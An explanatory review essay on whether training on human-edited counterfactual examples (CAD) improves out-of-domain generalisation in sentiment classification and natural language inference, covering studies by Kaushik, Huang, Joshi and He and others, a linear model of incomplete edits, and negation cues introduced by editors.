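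The choice of test sets may also have affected the results. Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2 both contain short extracts from film reviews, where genre could still predict the verdict. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues make a similar point about book reviews, where a genre cue that is useless for kitchen appliances may still work for audiobooks. But this can't explain the small gains on Amazon and Yelp, where the earlier studies had found improvements of several points.

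Other groups have used the human edits mainly in work on machine-written edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) includes the human edits as a baseline, and *CORE* (2022) uses them to train part of its editing system.

### How firm the gain is

Across the two studies by Kaushik's group, training on CAD beat training on an equal number of original reviews in 26 of 27 out-of-domain comparisons. This is weaker evidence than 27 independent tests would give, because every comparison used the same human edits and the same three sources of test text, and weak originals-only models would have skewed many of the results at once. Still, the gain appeared in classifiers as different as Naive Bayes and BERT and remained when the test sets were balanced, so it is probably real for training sets of a few thousand reviews.

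The size of the improvement is much less certain. For BERT, it was between 2 and 5 points on Amazon and Yelp, but these results have no measure of spread, and random noise could sometimes raise the baseline by as much. Someone who has 1,700 labelled reviews and can't get more would probably benefit from having them edited. For someone with more than 20,000 reviews, the CREST results give little reason to expect a gain of more than half a point.

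## Did human edits help natural language inference beyond its own domain?

Kaushik and colleagues tested their sentiment classifiers on Amazon, Yelp and Twitter data, but they tested their NLI classifiers only on original and revised SNLI pairs. Their NLI results can therefore show whether the edits corrected a weakness within SNLI, but not whether a classifier became better at inference in general. Huang, Liu and Bowman studied that broader question in 2020 and found that the edits mostly did not help.

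### Accuracy within SNLI

Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on seven training sets. They tested each resulting classifier on original pairs, on pairs with a revised premise, and on pairs with a revised hypothesis. The table gives the percentage correct:

| Trained on | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,666 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,332 revised premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
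| 3,332 revised hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| All 6,664 revisions | 64.7 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| Originals and revisions (8,330) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,330 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

After training on the 1,666 originals, BERT correctly labeled 39.7 percent of the pairs with a revised premise, about 5 points better than always choosing the most common label. Adding the revisions to the training set raised that to 64.6 percent, but raised accuracy on ordinary pairs by only 1.3 points. In the size-matched comparison, training on CAD gave accuracy 20 points higher on revised premises and 3.5 points higher on revised hypotheses, but 4.3 points lower on ordinary pairs.

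BERT trained on all 500,000 unedited SNLI pairs, sixty times as much data as the CAD model was trained on, did better than the CAD model on revised hypotheses but was 10 points behind it on revised premises.

Premises matter this much because a model that guesses from words in SNLI's hypotheses that hint at the label will give the old answer when only the premise has changed. When BERT is trained only on revised premises, each hypothesis comes with the two labels it did not originally have, so the model probably learns the opposite association, that a word such as "sleeping" points away from contradiction. That would explain why its accuracy on ordinary pairs was only 50.6 percent.

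After training on the combined set, the network that saw only the hypotheses was still about 9 points more accurate on ordinary pairs than always choosing the most common label, so some clues to the label must have remained. Each original hypothesis appears once with every label, so the clues must come from the 3,332 hypotheses that editors wrote, each of which appears with only one label. Kaushik and colleagues instead attribute most of the advantage to the original pairs, because accuracy fell to 32.4 percent when they trained the network on revisions alone. But without the original pairs, each original hypothesis appears only with its two new labels, and this reversed pattern could cancel out whatever the network learns from the new hypotheses.

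The gain on revised pairs doesn't seem to come from recognising the editors' style. BERT could often distinguish original film reviews from revised ones, but for sentence pairs its accuracy was only 64.8 percent with revised premises and 69.7 percent with revised hypotheses, compared with 66.7 percent for always answering "revised". The edits to sentence pairs therefore left few signs that BERT could use to detect them, and the 20-point gain on revised premises is good evidence that training on CAD made it rely more on the premise. However, the test pairs described the same kinds of scenes as the training pairs, and the same pool of workers had edited both sets.

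### The test on MNLI

SNLI's premises are short descriptions of scenes, such as a man standing on a river bank. To test beyond such scenes, Huang and colleagues used MNLI, a dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs with premises from ten sources, including government documents. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from MNLI with the premise "Conceptually cream skimming has two basic dimensions - product and geography" and the hypothesis "Product and geography are what make cream skimming work". The correct label is neutral, which a model can't work out from physical details such as where someone is or what they are holding.

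Huang and colleagues used RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT but pretrained on more text, in its smaller "base" version. They fine-tuned it on three kinds of training data:

- the 8,300 original and revised pairs;
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, for which they drew five different random samples;
- the 1,700 originals alone.

This study ran each round of training 20 times with different random seeds, learning rates and batch sizes, then compared median accuracies on MNLI's 20,000 validation pairs. Its comparison is therefore much more reliable than the first study's sentiment results, which had no measure of spread.

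The CAD model had a higher median accuracy on MNLI than the model trained on the 1,700 original pairs, but no higher than the models trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. So editing improved a small dataset, but labelling the same number of new pairs would have done about as well.

MNLI mostly contains ordinary sentences, on which a shortcut may do little harm, so Huang and colleagues also used two collections of harder examples. One is a set of "stress tests" that a program generated from MNLI to cover antonyms, numerical reasoning, word overlap, negation, differences in length, and spelling errors. The other is the diagnostic set from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Experts built the diagnostic set to test word meaning, sentence structure, logic, and background knowledge. Huang and colleagues scored it with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every prediction is right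 and about 0 when the predictions are unrelated to the correct labels.

On most of these categories, the model trained on CAD again did about as well as one trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The clearest exception was the negation stress test, where the CAD model did worse than even the model trained on 1,700 original examples. Every model scored below 3 percent on another set of adversarial examples, so those results don't distinguish between them.

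This is perhaps more disappointing for CAD than the MNLI result, because these examples are designed to expose models that rely on shortcuts. If training on the edits had made RoBERTa rely on what determines the label, the difference should have been easiest to see here.

### Does the result hold up?

Huang and colleagues drew five samples of ordinary pairs but had only one CAD set, built from 1,666 originals. Their runs therefore show how much the results vary with the training settings, but not how much they would vary with different originals or editors. They also used only one pretrained model.

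Joshi and He later tested the same edited pairs on MNLI with both BERT and RoBERTa. They compared CAD with an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs and averaged over five runs. The table gives mean accuracy on MNLI with its standard deviation:

| Model | Ordinary SNLI pairs | CAD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.7 ± 0.3 | 60.2 ± 1.0 | +0.5 |
| RoBERTa | 73.8 ± 1.2 | 70.0 ± 1.1 | −3.8 |

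BERT's gain of half a point is about as large as its standard error, so it may be due to chance. RoBERTa's loss is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Huang and colleagues had found that CAD did as well as ordinary data with RoBERTa, so the two results differ, perhaps because of the training settings or the sample of ordinary pairs. But neither study found an advantage for CAD with RoBERTa at this size.

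Joshi and He found that counterfactually augmented data beat the same amount of ordinary data when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. They point out that this doesn't contradict the findings of Huang and colleagues, who used all 8,300 examples.

In the first sentiment study, BERT gained 5.1 points on Amazon and 4.1 on Yelp when trained on CAD instead of the same number of original reviews, and somewhat less in the repeat with balanced test sets. It gained almost nothing on MNLI, so RoBERTa's better pretraining can't be the only reason CAD looks weaker for NLI. The amount of training data may be part of the reason, since the sentiment comparison used 3,400 reviews and the full NLI set has more than twice as many examples.

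### More examples, or more varied ones?

Why did CAD beat the 1,700 originals at all? Huang and colleagues suggest that the revisions may have helped simply by adding more varied text. They counted the distinct words and word sequences in each training set:

| Sequence length | 1,700 originals | CAD (8,300) | Ordinary pairs (8,300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 3,500 | 4,800 | 6,200 |
| Two words | 13,000 | 21,600 | 30,400 |
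| Three words | 19,900 | 36,300 | 52,300 |
| Four words | 21,500 | 42,500 | 60,200 |

The revisions roughly doubled the number of distinct four-word sequences, from 21,500 to 42,500, or about three new sequences per revision. If the ordinary set had started with the same originals, each of its additional pairs would have added nearly six. The difference results directly from the instructions, since an editor who changes only "eating" to "drinking" adds very little new text.

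This is a plausible explanation for the additive gain, but the counts don't establish it. The CAD set has more varied text than the originals, but it also has five times as many examples and includes pairs in which a small change alters the label. Any of these could have raised accuracy.

The size-matched comparison also fits poorly with the idea that variety alone matters. CAD had about 30 percent fewer distinct four-word sequences than the ordinary pairs, yet training on it worked about as well on MNLI. Variety may bring diminishing returns, so that the missing sequences would have added little. Or the label changes may have taught RoBERTa something useful that made up for the missing variety. In that case, editing would have a real benefit that the comparison doesn't show, though not one that makes an edited pair more useful than a new one.

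Comparing CAD with a smaller set of ordinary pairs that had the same number of distinct sequences would help separate these explanations, but Huang and colleagues didn't do this. *DISCO* (2022) used a large language model to write altered NLI examples, and reports that these were more varied than the human edits and improved generalisation more than existing augmentation methods did. This offers some indirect evidence that variety is important, but the two kinds of edit may also have differed in other ways.

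### How different is MNLI from SNLI?

MNLI's premises come from very different sources than SNLI's, but workers wrote its hypotheses in much the same way, reading a premise and writing one hypothesis for each label. Workers seem to develop similar habits in this task whatever the premise is about. In a sample of 8,500 MNLI pairs, for example, Bowman and colleagues found that 407 of the 461 hypotheses containing "no" were contradictions.

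This could put CAD at a disadvantage. In the sentiment experiments, the edits weakened cues such as film genre, which help little in judging reviews of kitchen appliances. In NLI, they weaken cues in the hypothesis, and many of these may still work on MNLI. A model trained on ordinary SNLI pairs could therefore gain some accuracy on MNLI by relying on the cues that the edits were meant to weaken. In this respect MNLI is only partly out of domain, and equal accuracy on it might understate what a model learned from CAD.

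Work by Bowman and colleagues can help examine this explanation, although it didn't test CAD in the strict sense. They collected several new NLI datasets of 8,500 pairs each, all with premises from Wikipedia. For one, annotators wrote three hypotheses from scratch, one for each label. For another, they edited three copies of the premise, each to fit a different label. For a third, they edited copies of a sentence similar to the premise that a program had found. No one changed the label of an existing pair, but the three edited hypotheses could differ by only a few words, much as CAD pairs do.

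They then trained RoBERTa, this time in its "large" version, on each dataset. To measure the giveaway cues, they also trained it on the hypotheses alone. The first two columns of figures below are accuracies on MNLI, and the last is a correlation multiplied by 100:

| How annotators made the hypotheses | MNLI, hypothesis only | MNLI, full pairs | GLUE diagnostic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote them from scratch | 52.2 | 81.5 | 40.5 |
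| Edited the premise | 39.4 | 79.8 | 35.5 |
| Edited a similar sentence | 50.7 | 82.6 | 33.9 |

The hypothesis-only score of 52.2 is far above the roughly 33 expected from guessing among three equally common labels. A model trained only on hypotheses about Wikipedia sentences could therefore predict many MNLI labels, so the cues in hypotheses carry over from one source of premises to another. SNLI's cues probably carry over too, though this experiment doesn't measure them. Editing the premise removed most of the advantage over guessing, and the premise-edited dataset also gave the lowest accuracy on full MNLI pairs. With only three datasets this is weak evidence, but it's what one would expect if the cues that editing removes raise accuracy on MNLI.

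The GLUE diagnostic results are harder to explain this way. Experts wrote those examples to test models, so the examples are less likely to contain the habits of workers writing three hypotheses per premise. If lost cues were the main reason for the weak MNLI results, the two edited datasets should have matched or beaten the dataset that people wrote from scratch, but both did clearly worse. Huang and colleagues also found that CAD was no better than ordinary data on most of the diagnostic set's categories.

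Bowman and colleagues mainly wanted data that would help models learn other tasks, so they ran a further test. They first trained a model on one of the NLI datasets, then fine-tuned it separately on eight other tasks, including question answering and working out what a pronoun refers to. The table gives the average score over the eight tasks for RoBERTa and for XLNet, another pretrained model with a different design:

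| NLI data used first | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 62.7 |
| Hypotheses written from scratch | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Hypotheses edited from the premise | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Hypotheses edited from a similar sentence | 70.3 | 67.2 |

All three datasets helped, but the edited ones helped less with both models. This result is more convincing because the order of data collection should, if anything, have favoured the edited data. Many annotators worked on several of the datasets and had received more feedback by the time they began editing.

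These experiments can't show that minimal label-changing edits would have done equally badly, because annotators could rewrite or delete the text they started from. But they show that a dataset can contain fewer giveaway cues and still produce a model that generalises no better. Similarly, Kaushik and colleagues found that training on CAD greatly reduced what a model could learn from the hypothesis alone. This is an improvement in the data, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned a better way of relating the hypothesis to the premise.

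Later work hasn't widened the range of tests much. *PairCFR*, for instance, counts five NLI test sets as out of domain. Two are the halves of MNLI's validation data, and the other three are stress tests for negation, spelling errors and word overlap, of kinds that a program generated from MNLI. These results don't show whether human edits would help a model check claims against contracts or medical notes.

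## Does editing only some of the causal features hold models back?

Editing gave little or no advantage on MNLI, and Joshi and He suggest a reason that could apply even if editors are careful. If every editor reversed a hypothesis by changing its verb, as in the earlier example of the children eating pizza, the number of children would seem as irrelevant to the label as "horror" does in edited film reviews. A Naive Bayes classifier trained on those edits would give number words no weight, although it might have learned to use them from ordinary pairs. Joshi and He studied how much this matters, first in a small mathematical model and then with RoBERTa.

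### A linear model of editing

In the mathematical model, a text is a list of numbers, one for each feature, and its label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The causal features have averages μ_r in positive texts and −μ_r in negative ones. The spurious features have averages μ_s and −μ_s in the training data, but this relation may change in new data. Each feature varies around its average with variance 1, so features with averages further from zero predict the label better.

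The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Least-squares regression chooses the weights that minimize the average squared gap between this sum and the label. With unlimited data, the solution is *w* = Cov(*x*, *x*)⁻¹ Cov(*x*, *y*). Cov(*x*, *y*) measures how closely each feature follows the label, and the inverse of Cov(*x*, *x*) corrects for features that carry overlapping information.

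An edit adds a fixed vector to the text and flips the label. Joshi and He use the vector that makes the new label most likely without changing the spurious features. For a positive text, the vector is −2μ_r. For example, if a causal feature averages 1 in positive texts, the edit subtracts 2, and the edited texts average −1, like ordinary negative texts.

Suppose the editors change only some of the causal features, with averages μ_r1, and leave the others, with averages μ_r2, unchanged. The unedited features correlate with the label in the originals and correlate equally strongly in the opposite direction in the revisions, so their covariance with the label over the whole training set is zero. The same is true of the spurious features, so the regression treats both groups alike.

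To put numbers on this, Joshi and He assume that the squared averages of the causal features add up to 1, and that those of the spurious features do too. Let *a* be the part of the causal total that belongs to the edited features. The weights are then:

| Training data | Edited causal features | Unedited causal features | Spurious features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | μ_r1 / 3 | μ_r2 / 3 | μ_s / 3 |
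| Originals and complete edits | μ_r1 / 2 | none left unedited | 0 |
| Originals and incomplete edits | μ_r1 / (1 + *a*) | 0 | 0 |

When editors change every causal feature, the regression produces what Joshi and He call the invariant model, the best linear model that uses only causal features. When editors change only some causal features, the regression drops the spurious features but also every causal feature left unchanged.

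### How much do editors have to change?

Incomplete editing can be better or worse than no editing because it removes something useful as well as something harmful. Joshi and He compare incomplete editing with no editing on test texts whose spurious features are unrelated to the label. They define a model's error as the average squared difference between its predictions and those of the invariant model.

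Without CAD, the error is 1/6. One third of it comes from giving the causal features too little weight, and two thirds from giving the spurious features any weight. Joshi and He state in Proposition 1 that incomplete edits give an error larger than 1/6 whenever *a* is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767. By that threshold, editors would have to cover more than three quarters of the causal signal before CAD reduced the error.

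That threshold is wrong. A direct calculation from the same assumptions gives an error of (1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*)) for incomplete edits, which equals 1/6 when *a* is 0.5. The proof in the paper's appendix mistakenly sets the covariance between edited and unedited causal features to zero. The two groups are independent within each label, but both are high in positive texts and low in negative ones, so they are correlated across all texts. Including this covariance changes one term in the expanded square from *a* to 2*a*/(1 + *a*).

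The difference is easiest to see with four equally strong causal features, each contributing 0.25 to the total:

| Causal features edited | *a* | Error in Joshi and He's proof | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CAD | – | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.450 | 0.300 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.179 | 0.071 |
| 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Editing three of the four features gives slightly more error than no editing under the published formula, but less than half the error of no editing under the corrected one. Editing only some of the features can still make a model worse, since editing just one of the four nearly doubles the error even under the corrected formula.

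*Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, which calls the effect "myopia", supports the lower threshold using a different method. It uses Fisher's linear discriminant, which finds the direction that best separates two groups, and measures the angle between a classifier's weights and those of an ideal classifier that uses every causal feature. Putting Joshi and He's assumptions into its formula also gives a crossing point of 0.5.

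However, the threshold depends on how strong the spurious features are. If their squared averages add up to *s* instead of 1, both methods give a threshold of 1/(1 + *s*). Editors need to cover only a quarter of the causal signal when the spurious features are strong (*s* = 3), but three quarters when they are weak (*s* = 1/3). Incomplete editing can help more when shortcuts are strong because there is more to gain from removing them, while the potential loss is the same.

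The model also assumes that every editor changes the same features, but real edits are much less uniform. Suppose there are two equally strong causal features, and half of the revisions change one while half change the other. Each feature then keeps about 73 percent of its weight in the invariant model, and the error falls to about 0.05, compared with 0.17 without CAD.

But spreading the edits over more features weakens this benefit. With four features, each changed in a quarter of the revisions, the weights shrink to 37 percent of their invariant values and the error rises to 0.20. The balance between causal and spurious features is still much better than without CAD, so the higher error is mostly due to predictions that are too small in magnitude, which matters less when a classifier only chooses a label. This suggests that an incomplete edit needn't be harmful in itself. The harm is greatest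 when the same causal feature goes unedited throughout the dataset.

The paper on myopia uses the idea to explain why CAD helped more with sentiment than with NLI. It argues that sentiment has relatively few causal features, so the edits cover most of them, while an inference can depend on many different things. This explanation fits the results, but it was proposed after them. The edits could cover most sentiment features despite low agreement between editors of the same film review, because words such as "great" and "awful" recur in many reviews, and a word that one editor misses is likely to be edited elsewhere. In NLI, by contrast, the label may depend on a bicycle in one pair and a beach in the next.

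### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

Real sentences don't come with a list of causal features. Joshi and He therefore used their six grammatical types of edit as a stand-in, both for SNLI and for the edited yes/no questions that Khashabi and colleagues had built from BoolQ, a dataset of questions about short passages. The counts below include the originals as well as the revisions:

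| Edit type | Example | SNLI | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced phrase | "saw" → "had just met" | 2,760 | 1,866 |
| Replaced word | "swimming" → "running" | 1,568 | 1,737 |
| Inserted words | "the man" → "the tall man" | 1,462 | 536 |
| Deleted words | "the lazy person" → "the person" | 562 | 44 |
| Number | "many children" → "three children" | 344 | 414 |
| Negation | "is fetching" → "is not fetching" | 200 | 683 |

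For SNLI, they trained RoBERTa on one edit type at a time, using 700 originals and 700 revisions. Only the three largest types had enough examples for this. The baseline was RoBERTa trained on 1,400 unedited SNLI pairs. They then tested each model on all six types, with originals and revisions in every test set, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Scores on the type a model was trained on are in italics:

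| Trained on | Replaced word | Inserted words | Replaced phrase | Number | Negation | Deleted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Replaced words | *79.7* | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | *79.3* | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | *75.3* | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

The model trained on insertions was 79.3 percent accurate on insertions but 55.0 percent on negations, compared with 69.3 percent after training on unedited pairs. On the five types of edit it hadn't trained on, it averaged about 6 points below the baseline, and the model trained on replaced words averaged almost 5 points below. The linear model predicts this pattern.

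Replaced phrases are an exception, since training on them gave about the same average as the baseline on the other five types. Joshi and He suggest this is because the category is broad. Replacing a phrase can change almost anything in a sentence, and many word replacements are practically a special case of phrase replacement. Oddly, the model trained on replaced phrases did slightly worse than the baseline on that same type.

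The size of the negation result is uncertain because that test set has only 80 examples. A gap of 14 points is about 11 examples, and each score has a sampling error of 5 or 6 points. The baseline is also a problem, since it came from a single sample of unedited pairs. Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples of the data. The table gives each model's gain or loss relative to the new average baseline:

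| Trained on | Replaced word | Inserted words | Replaced phrase | Number | Negation | Deleted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | *+6.8* | +2.7 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +3.4 |
| Inserted words | −4.0 | *+7.6* | −2.1 | −1.0 | −9.0 | +5.2 |
| Replaced phrases | +2.2 | +5.2 | *+1.6* | +1.7 | +0.5 | +6.8 |

The first baseline seems to have come from a lucky sample, because the average over five samples is lower on all six edit types. Compared with that fairer baseline, training on replaced words or phrases helped a little on every other type. Only training on insertions did harm, mostly on negations. Joshi and He say that most of their trends hold across the samples, which is true of the advantage a model has on its own edit type. But only the insertion results now support the more worrying claim that edits of one type can leave a model worse than no edits would.

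A further experiment used the same number of revisions, 700, in a training set of 7,000 examples. Training with insertions no longer hurt performance on negations, where the model scored 77.3 percent, the same as the baseline. A model's advantage on the type of edit it was trained on also shrank, to 3.6 points for replaced words and about 1 point for the other two types. Joshi and He think that the many unedited examples keep the model from fitting one type of edit too closely.

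Editing only a few texts protects neglected causal features, but it also preserves most of a spurious correlation. If a tenth of the texts are revisions, a neglected causal feature and a spurious feature such as film genre each keep 80 percent of their covariance with the label in the linear model.

### Yes/no questions

Joshi and He couldn't run the BoolQ experiment in the same way, because RoBERTa did no better than guessing when they trained it only on edited questions. They used the full BoolQ training set instead, 9,427 questions, and replaced 683 of them with edited ones of a single type. Edited questions therefore made up only about 7 percent of the training data. Deletions were too rare to test:

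| Trained on | Replaced word | Negation | Replaced phrase | Number | Inserted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited questions | 65.8 | 62.6 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 57.1 |
| With replaced words | *77.4* | 64.3 | 80.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 |
| With negations | 63.2 | *72.9* | 66.7 | 61.8 | 65.4 |
| With replaced phrases | 72.3 | 64.9 | *75.6* | 70.0 | 64.9 |

Here, ten of the twelve scores on types that a model hadn't trained on are higher than the baseline, some by 8 points or more. Both losses came from training on negations and are only 2 or 3 points, about as large as the variation between seeds. The main support for the worry about incomplete edits is that training on negations helped much less with replaced words and phrases than training on either of those types helped with the other.

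One result fits the theory poorly. Training on replaced words gave 80.8 percent accuracy on replaced phrases, 5 points more than training on replaced phrases did. If each type of edit represented its own causal features, training on the type being tested should have given the highest accuracy.

The large gains may also have a simpler cause. All the test questions came from the same editing project as the edited training questions, so training on almost any of those edited questions could help a model. It would learn, for instance, that two nearly identical questions about a passage can have different answers. Gains from learning this wouldn't be evidence that the edits covered any particular causal feature.

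### More types, and more examples

Real CAD contains all six edit types, so Joshi and He also tested whether a mixture generalises better. They started with 1,400 SNLI examples whose edits were all insertions, then added one edit type at a time while keeping the total at 1,400. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types, and with all six it was higher than after training on 1,400 unedited pairs.

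This is some of the best evidence in the study that variety matters, because the test sentences are ordinary MNLI pairs and the training set stays the same size. But the series starts with insertions, the one type that did harm in the transfer experiment, so adding almost anything else might have helped by reducing the number of insertions. Separating the effect of variety from the effect of the types chosen would require adding the types in several orders, or comparing the full mixture with 1,400 examples of replaced phrases alone.

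Joshi and He tested whether collecting more CAD would provide more varied edits, comparing increasing amounts of it with equal numbers of unedited SNLI pairs. On MNLI, models trained on CAD led at first, but the lead ended at about 2,000 examples because their accuracy levelled off while that of models trained on unedited data kept improving. Joshi and He conclude that new edits don't introduce new types of change as fast as new texts introduce new causal features.

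Joshi and He repeated the comparison on questions, using a subset of MultiRC, another reading-comprehension dataset, as the out-of-domain test. CAD did about as well as unedited data at around 1,000 examples, and adding more CAD made the results worse. They suspect that the model was overfitting to the types of edit in BoolQ. This is possible, but the results for small amounts of data are hard to interpret because, in their first trials, training on edited questions alone gave accuracy no better than chance.

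The SNLI curve also has other plausible explanations. A CAD set has fewer separate originals than an unedited set of the same size and, as Huang and colleagues found, fewer distinct word sequences. Models trained on unedited data could therefore overtake those trained on CAD just because their data covers more vocabulary and more scenes, even if the edits changed every causal feature. They may also learn cues in the hypotheses that still work on MNLI.

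*Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* does not find the same crossover. It compares the same human edits with an equal amount of original data and reports that CAD generally did better on both sentiment and NLI. The exception was a Bi-LSTM on NLI, which means little because that model's accuracy on MNLI was close to guessing.

The two studies report nearly the same MNLI accuracy for RoBERTa trained on CAD. The myopia paper's 71.0 percent is only one point above Joshi and He's figure, so the disagreement must be mainly about the unedited baseline. Different SNLI samples could explain part of it, since the choice of sample moved the baseline by several points in the transfer experiment. Joshi and He's result has stronger support at full size, because they report the variation over five runs and the earlier null result on MNLI also suggests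 no advantage for CAD. The figure of 2,000 examples probably depends a good deal on the sample and the training settings.

### Similar wording or missing features?

Joshi and He describe the problem as a lack of diversity, which could mean two things. The edits may repeat the same few words and constructions, or they may miss some of the causal features, so that a model never learns to use them. Either problem can occur without the other, since editors could change only verbs but use a thousand different ones, or change every relevant part of a sentence with the same few words. The remedies also differ, because asking editors to vary their wording would not help a model learn a causal feature that nobody edits.

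The linear model contains no wording, so it concerns only missing features. It shows that missing features can do harm, but not how often they do so in real CAD. The transfer experiments come closer to that question, but they directly measure grammatical form, and an edit's form does not identify the causal feature it changes. An editor can make a statement about two children false by changing "two" to "three", inserting "and their cousin", or replacing "the two children" with "the whole class". All three edit types change the same causal feature, the number of people. Replacing a word is a single edit type, but it can change different causal features, such as an action, a place or a colour.

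A model could fail on a new edit type even if it had learned the right causal feature, because the feature appears in an unfamiliar form. *Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) describes a closely related problem with NLI challenge sets, each of which tests one kind of inference. A model can learn to do well on one set and still fail on another that tests the same kind of inference with, for example, more complex syntax. So failure on a new set doesn't show that the model lacks the underlying ability.

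The labels could also explain the poor result with insertions. Editors often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a detail, while a negation typically turns an entailment into a contradiction. A model trained only on insertions might learn that extra words mean "neutral", and then misjudge a hypothesis with an added "not". Joshi and He don't report how the labels are distributed within each edit type, so readers can't check this. They also chose the best version of each model by its accuracy on development data that included the edit type it was trained on. This would favour specialised models and could make the gap between familiar and unfamiliar types look larger.

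The rise in MNLI accuracy as the edits became more varied fits both claims, because each new type of edit adds new wording and probably new causal features. The learning curves don't settle the question either. An experiment could distinguish between the claims by holding the grammatical form constant. One group of editors would replace only verbs, and another would replace single words of any kind, with equally varied vocabulary. If the second group's edits gave better results on ordinary out-of-domain text, missing features would be the more likely cause.

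Other evidence does suggest that edits leave out features that matter. The myopia paper examines the mistakes that a RoBERTa sentiment classifier trained on CAD made on the film-review extracts in SST-2. It labelled positive sentences negative unusually often, especially when their structure was complicated. One extract calls a film predictable but says that it "jumps through the expected hoops with style and even some depth". A classifier trained on original reviews was 99 percent confident that this was positive, while the one trained on CAD leaned slightly towards negative.

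The paper argues that these mistakes occur because minimal edits mostly change words and keep the sentence structure. Structure is a causal feature, because "but" signals which half of the sentence to believe, yet in CAD it often looks irrelevant. The examples are hand-picked, though, and the mistakes may have another cause. Editors often made a review negative by leaving its praise in place and adding a reservation. A classifier trained on many such reviews could too often label sentences that mix praise with doubt as negative.

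In NLI, Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT's out-of-domain accuracy fell by 21 to 32 points when they replaced the words people had marked as reasons for a label with random words. It still fell by 2 to 6 points when they replaced all the other words instead. So people had marked most of what the model needed, but probably not all of it.

Work on sexism and hate speech also favours more varied edits. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) reports less unintended bias when the training data combines edits to the words that express the abuse with more general edits. Joshi and He propose having a language model rewrite different parts of each text and paying people only to label the results. Some causal features go unedited because people choose which part of the text to change, and under this proposal they would no longer make that choice.

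## Do human edits bring in spurious cues of their own?

Editors who keep changing the same part of a sentence leave other causal features out of the training data. They also add words, and if many editors use the same word to produce the same label, a classifier can learn to predict the label from that word alone.

In NLI, negation is the obvious candidate for a spurious cue. To turn "The man is sleeping" from an entailment into a contradiction, an editor can think of something else the man might be doing, or can just add "not". Adding "not" is quick, and it changes so little that it follows the instruction to avoid unnecessary edits. Kaushik and colleagues paid per revision, which gave the editors another reason to choose the quickest change. Each of these edits can be correct, but across the dataset "not" may accompany contradictions more often than it did before.

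### A small count

As an example with invented counts, suppose editors use the SNLI procedure to revise 300 NLI pairs, 100 with each label, writing two new premises and two new hypotheses for each pair. Twelve of the original pairs have a negation word in the hypothesis, and six of those are contradictions. Each new premise is paired with the original hypothesis to give a different label, so the 12 negated hypotheses appear another 24 times. The editors also write 200 new hypotheses for each label, and negation words appear in 40 of the contradictions but only three of the entailments and three of the neutral hypotheses.

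| Pairs with a negated hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Contradiction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 3 | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| Added by premise edits | 9 | 9 | 6 | 25% |
| Added by hypothesis edits | 3 | 3 | 40 | 87% |
| Combined | 15 | 15 | 52 | 63% |

Negation predicts contradiction better in the edited data than in the originals. The premise edits balance the old hypotheses across the labels. Without those edits, 79 percent of the examples with negation would be labeled contradiction.

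The result depends on how often editors use negation. In this example, the link between negation and contradiction weakens if fewer than 18 of the 200 new contradictions contain a negation word, and strengthens if more than 18 do. A few edits can make a large difference because negation was rare to begin with. The 40 negated contradictions are about 3 percent of the 1,200 revisions, roughly the share of SNLI edits that Joshi and He classed as changes to negation.

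### Negation in the SNLI edits

Huang and colleagues found the first sign that human edits bring in spurious cues in their negation stress test, which appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MNLI's validation data. The phrase is always true, so the correct label stays the same, but a model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction will get many of the entailment and neutral pairs wrong.

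RoBERTa did worse on this test after training on CAD than after training on the 1,700 originals alone. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened a link between negation and contradiction already present in the originals, but they didn't count how often the two occurred together.

Joshi and He later did. Among original hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't", contradiction was already the most common label, and its share was higher in the CAD set. They also compared models trained on CAD and on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. Besides the stress test, they used MNLI pairs in which the hypothesis contains a negation word but is not a contradiction:

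| Training data | Negation stress test | MNLI pairs with negation but no contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 57.5 ± 4.6 | 63.3 ± 3.8 |
| CAD | 49.6 ± 1.5 | 55.7 ± 4.2 |

Both gaps are at least three times their standard error if these results, like the paper's others, are averages over five runs. The appended phrase is so odd that it could confuse a model for reasons unrelated to negation, but the gap was almost the same on the MNLI pairs, which are ordinary sentences written by people.

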